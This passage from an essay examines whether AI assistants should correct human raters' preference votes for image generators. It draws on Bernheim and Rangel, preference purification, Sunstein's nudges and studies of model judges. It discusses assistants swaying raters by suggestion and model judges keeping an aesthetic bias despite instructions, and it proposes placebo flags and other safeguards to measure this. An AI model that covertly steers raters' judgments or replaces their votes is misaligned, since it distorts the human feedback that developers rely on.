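They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The ancillary condition, d, is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner doesn't treat as relevant to which option is better. It might be the time of the choice, the way someone presents the information, or which option is the default. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. Option x then counts as better than option y if

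y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have x. A single contrary choice is enough to leave the question open.

Suppose a rater compares a glossy portrait with a plain one under three conditions. She picks the glossy one when she sees them side by side for five seconds, but the plain one when she has a minute or sees them on separate days. If all three conditions are admissible, neither portrait counts as better. If the developer has good reason to exclude the five-second choice, the plain portrait counts as better because the other two choices agree. But if she had still picked the glossy one after a minute, those two choices would conflict, and neither portrait would count as better even with the five-second choice excluded.

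Bernheim and Rangel regard the condition under which a person chooses as suspect if she misunderstands her options. She may have overlooked something, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted what would follow from her choice. In one of their examples, a man chooses one option when he hears a description of both, and the other option when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we have reason to trust the first choice, because he probably couldn't read the written part.

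This kind of evidence doesn't depend on which option he chose. A developer could likewise ask people who viewed the image for five seconds whether the guitar strings were tight. If they couldn't say, she would have reason to doubt their votes in a comparison where the strings mattered. A preference for gloss would not by itself be a reason to doubt them.

On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person made it under suspect conditions and chose differently under better ones. To call a hurried choice a mistake, the developer also needs an unhurried choice by the same person that went the other way.

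The framework strictly limits overrides. If a person chooses an option under an admissible condition, no other available option can count as strictly better. A developer who accepts this may replace a rater's vote only if it came from a suspect condition, and only with a choice the same rater made elsewhere. Bernheim and Rangel allow an exception for young children and for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia. Liking smooth skin does not qualify a rater for this exception. When the exception does apply, a planner could look at what similar people with sound judgment choose.

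The developer might try to settle a conflict between a rater's votes by asking which she would rather have counted. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is another choice, made under its own conditions, and that someone could then ask her to choose between that answer and the earlier ones, without end. Like Watson's objection to second-order desires, this regress is a problem for reflective endorsement. Her considered judgment needs further support, such as a newly learned fact, before it can outrank her earlier votes.

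A developer must also decide which features belong to the picture and which to the conditions of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour belongs to the car because it stays the same whoever picks it. If a friend chose the landscape for the rater, she would receive it without the duller picture that had been next to it on the screen, so a developer has a case for treating the side-by-side contrast as an ancillary condition. But the way the landscape looks on her living-room wall is part of what she receives, so the developer shouldn't dismiss her liking for it there as an effect of how it was presented.

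To apply this framework to a preference dataset, developers would have to show the same pairs to the same raters under several conditions. The framework compares choices by one person, while developers usually pool votes from many people who see each pair once. If the share of votes for gloss fell from 60 percent in one condition to 40 percent in another, that wouldn't show which individuals had changed their minds.

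The developer could start with a small sample. If viewing an image for a minute or waiting a day hardly ever changed a rater's vote, the developer could reasonably take most votes at face value. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when a person's choices depart only slightly from the standard assumptions of consistency, the standard method of inferring preferences from choices gives roughly the right answer.

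### Is there a truer rater underneath?

In economics, "preference purification" means treating a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what she would have chosen if she had not made them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this assumes each person has an inner rational self with consistent preferences, and a faulty psychological shell that keeps her from acting on them. They object that nobody has explained how this inner self reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

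An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates how hard it is to tell which of two conflicting preferences is mistaken. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems unreasonable, since both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but nothing in the experiment shows which price was mistaken. Similarly, a rater may prefer a glossy landscape to a plain one when she sees them side by side, but prefer the plain one when she sees each alone. Her choices conflict, but it doesn't follow that the second reveals her real taste.

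Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who pays more for the same amount has made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking about her taste. Slack strings in a picture for a guitar lesson are a mistake of this kind. A similar ranking is much harder to find for golden light.

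Infante and colleagues also describe SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. They ask whether the cake's position would also affect SuperReasoner. It might, because perfect reasoning doesn't obviously make someone indifferent to what catches his eye.

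If SuperReasoner compared two landscapes, he might still find the plain one dull next to the vivid one, because intelligence and self-control wouldn't change how his eyes respond to neighbouring colours. Since every picture appears next to something, an assistant that claimed to know what a rater would choose "without the contrast effect" would have to say which surroundings show the picture as it really is.

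Infante and colleagues also criticize Bernheim and Rangel, because excluding suspect choices is a way of purifying the data. The objection is only partly fair to Bernheim and Rangel, who don't try to discover a hidden preference and whose verdicts have to agree with choices the person actually made. But their method often gives no verdict, which is why Infante and colleagues call the version without exclusions "rather unhelpful". The objection applies more strongly to an assistant that predicts how a rater would vote if she were thinking clearly, since there is no actual vote to check the prediction against.

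A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only structural rationality and so doesn't have to assume an inner rational agent. This defense would help with a rater who says the picture should follow the prompt but votes for one that doesn't, because her two attitudes conflict. It gives no reason to correct a rater who likes gloss and whose attitudes already fit together.

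### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Another answer is to judge an intervention by what the person thinks of the result. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without taking options away. They said the aim should be to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) defends that phrase against a paper in which Sugden draws on his work with Infante and Lecouteux.

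Sunstein divides nudges into three kinds. In the first, a person already knows what she wants and the nudge helps her get it, as a satnav helps a driver reach her chosen destination. An assistant does this when it tells a user who asked for a documentary portrait that the face in the image has no pores. In the second, the person has a problem with self-control and welcomes help, like a smoker who wants to quit. A rater might similarly wish she didn't vote for flawless faces so easily, although nobody should assume this without asking her.

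In the third case, the nudge itself creates or changes the preference. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and emphasises what he could lose by refusing, but declines if the doctor recommends against it and emphasises what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will think himself better off either way.

Many votes between glossy and plain portraits may be cases like this. A rater might choose the plain portrait if the assistant points out the waxy skin, or the glossy one if it points out the warm light, and be equally content either way. Sunstein admits that his criterion doesn't give a single answer in such cases. He suggests measuring people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people usually choose when they make an active choice. The second suggestion brings back the informed-rater standard and the difficulties of deciding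 who is informed.

The criterion still rules out steering raters towards plain portraits if they dislike the portraits afterwards, because the steering has then failed by their own judgment. Their approval would be weaker evidence of success, because the steering may have shaped their taste, as a generator can shape its users' taste. Sunstein acknowledges this worry and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

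Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the title phrase. As Sunstein describes Sugden's original argument, one meaning covers only people with self-control problems, and the other appeals to latent preferences, which people would supposedly reveal if they reasoned perfectly. In a passage of the reply that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden calls the idea of latent preference "psychologically ungrounded".

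Sunstein accepts that his criterion allows a mild form of paternalism, in which the planner may know better than the chooser how to reach her goal but doesn't choose the goal for her. He also insists on leaving her free to choose. His defence can therefore cover an assistant that points out a fact or rearranges the pictures, because the rater can ignore it and vote for the glossier picture, but it doesn't cover an assistant that replaces her vote.

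### Separating information from suggestion

An assistant that only flags facts about pictures can still influence a rater's vote in two ways. The rater may learn something from the flag, or she may vote against a picture simply because the assistant seems to disapprove of it. A developer can estimate the second effect with placebo flags, which look like real ones and sound just as confident but mark something irrelevant to the choice, such as a harmless shadow.

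In an invented example, three similar groups of raters each cast 1,000 votes on the same pairs. Gloss gets 600 votes without flags, 400 with true flags and 550 with placebo flags. True flags therefore reduce the vote for gloss by 200. If the effects of suggestion and information simply add together, suggestion explains 50 of those votes and information explains the other 150. Subtracting only the 150 from the original 600 leaves 450.

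Glossy images lose their majority whether the developer uses the 400 votes cast with true flags or the corrected figure of 450, but training could turn this small difference into a large one. The generator in the earlier example makes only glossy and plain images, half of each before training. With β, the penalty weight, set at 0.1, the formulas given earlier imply that training on the original votes would lead it to make 98 percent glossy images. Training on the corrected figure would lead to 12 percent, and training on the uncorrected 400 would lead to 2 percent. Without the correction, the assistant's power of suggestion would therefore remove most of the glossy images that the information alone would have left.

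The corrected figure of 450 is also uncertain, because it combines three counts that are each subject to chance. If the votes are independent, its 95 percent range runs from about 397 to 503, so three thousand votes are not quite enough to establish that information alone would have ended the majority for gloss.

The assumption that the effects add could be wrong too. A rater who checks a true flag and finds a real flaw may trust the assistant more from then on, so true flags could sway raters by suggestion more than placebos do. If suggestion explained more than 100 of the 200 lost votes, gloss would keep its majority after the correction. But some raters swayed by a placebo might also have changed their votes on the information alone. If all 50 would have done so, the right figure would be 400.

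The placebo also has to be well made. If raters can see at once that the shadow is harmless, they will ignore the flag, and the experiment will underestimate the effect of suggestion. If the shadow does spoil the picture slightly, the flag is informative, and the experiment will overestimate that effect. Placing both kinds of flag on plain pictures would also help, because raters may find criticism of gloss easier to believe.

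The calculation corrects a total, but it can't justify replacing any particular person's vote because it doesn't show which raters changed their minds for good reasons.

### Assistants have tastes of their own

An assistant's scores and comments consistently favour some kinds of picture, and in that sense it has a taste. If its taste differs from the raters', a developer who uses the assistant to correct them may only be replacing one bias with another.

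In *What Makes a Good Generated Image*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) compared how people and models judged the same pairs of images. More than 40 AI researchers each rated at least 30 pairs from 14 open image generators. They compared the images on aesthetics, visible artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present, and gave an overall judgment. Several multimodal models, which can read both text and images, answered the same questions.

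The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o came closest to the human raters on the overall judgment, with 0.18. It scored 0.23 for the presence of objects but only 0.13 for aesthetics and 0.12 for artefacts. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the models align well with people overall. That seems generous, although GPT-4o's overall ratings had a stronger correlation of 0.46 with the human ones. The raters used a five-level scale, so a model could lean the same way as a person without choosing the same level. Only one person rated each pair, so we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

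The models also seemed to reach their overall judgments differently from people. People's overall ratings correlated with every quality except the presence of the requested objects, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlated strongly with that quality. If such a model wrote the critiques, it might keep drawing raters' attention to missing objects that they would otherwise overlook or forgive. A developer who cares about the prompt could welcome this. But it would bring the votes closer to the assistant's priorities, and correlations alone can't establish whose priorities are better.

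Assistants may also be poor at finding the flaws that raters most need help with. In another test, Parthasarathy and colleagues used computer-generated bodies, half of them with joints outside the normal range. People were better at identifying the distorted bodies than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were. Newer models may have caught up, but a developer should check before letting an assistant judge anatomy.

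Models built specifically to predict preferences aren't automatically safer. HPSv3 scored happy faces higher even when the prompt specified angry ones, and the automatic judges that Zhu and colleagues tested predicted professional designers' choices only slightly better than chance.

A developer might hope to remove an assistant's taste by telling it to be fair. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, to compare generated designs with award-winning ones. Its instructions for posters told it not to prefer photorealism, complexity, polish or conventional taste by default, and said that deliberate roughness could succeed. The model wrote 403 briefs based on the winning works, 100 for posters and 303 for other kinds of design. Six image generators then each made one image for every brief. The model scored each image on five qualities without knowing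 where it came from.

ArtArk was the only generator to beat the award-winning works on average. It scored 79.6 out of 100 for posters, against 78.3 for the winners, and 80.7 for the other designs, against 80.3. On posters, all six generators scored 5.8 to 12.8 points higher than the winners for visual organisation. All six scored lower than the winners for creative originality on both sets.

We might expect this pattern from a judge that still favoured tidy, finished layouts. For one poster about a swimming parade in Vienna, the judge gave ArtArk 82.5 and the award winner 67. But the generated posters may have been better organised, and the winners may have earned their prizes through ideas that made them harder to read. The award juries didn't judge the generated posters, and the study relied on a single model to score both sets. Its researchers chose a model over designers to save money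 and make the results easier to reproduce. Without designers' scores for the same images, the results only suggest that the model favours tidy layouts.

The ranking also depends on the weight given to originality, which is 30 percent of the total score. If that weight were more than about 43 percent for posters, or 36 percent for the other designs, ArtArk would fall behind the winners. The project's code and data are in an online repository named ArtArk-AI, which suggests that the researchers are connected to ArtArk. The connection doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the comparison with different judges.

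A developer could test more directly whether an instruction to ignore polish works by making several versions of the same poster that differ only in polish and having the assistant score each one separately. If the scores rise with polish, and the brief gives no reason to favor it, the instruction has failed.

### Safeguards that both sides could accept

People who trust raters' votes and people who think gloss exploits raters could agree on much of the procedure. Developers should keep every original vote and store any later vote beside it. Both groups could then see what raters liked before anyone advised them and what changed after they had help.

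The assistant should look for the same faults in both pictures and mark only those a rater can check for herself. It should also tell her what the picture is for, if anyone knows. Critics and defenders of gloss both have reason to want placebo flags, because without them neither side can show whether the real flags informed raters or merely put them off.

The developer should decide which votes to treat as suspect before she sees which side would benefit. Bernheim and Rangel recommend calling doubtful conditions "provisionally suspect" and reporting whether the conclusion still holds when choices made under them are included. For the 1,000 votes from the start of this section, she would report 60 percent for gloss with every vote counted and 50 percent without the hasty ones. A reader who thinks a two-second glance is a good way to judge a picture can then use the first figure.

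Whoever chooses the assistant should test it for aesthetic bias, and preferably use more than one assistant, from different companies. They should test each one on pictures that raters have already judged carefully without help. If two assistants push raters in opposite directions on the same pair of pictures, at least one is probably doing more than supplying facts.

Replacing votes calls for the most caution. Both sides could accept replacing a vote when the rater has misread the instruction, for example by picking the smiling face when asked which looked angry. Even then, it would be better to show her the instruction again and let her correct her vote. If she has left, the developer can discard the vote or ask another person, and should mark any new vote as someone else's.

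Some raters have seen the flaws, know what the picture is for, have had time to look, and still prefer the glossy portrait. If they were asked which portrait they like better, the developer should record their answer. A developer who still wants the generator to make fewer glossy pictures can add a separate reward for variety or visible skin texture, and publish it as their own design decision, without changing the raters' votes.
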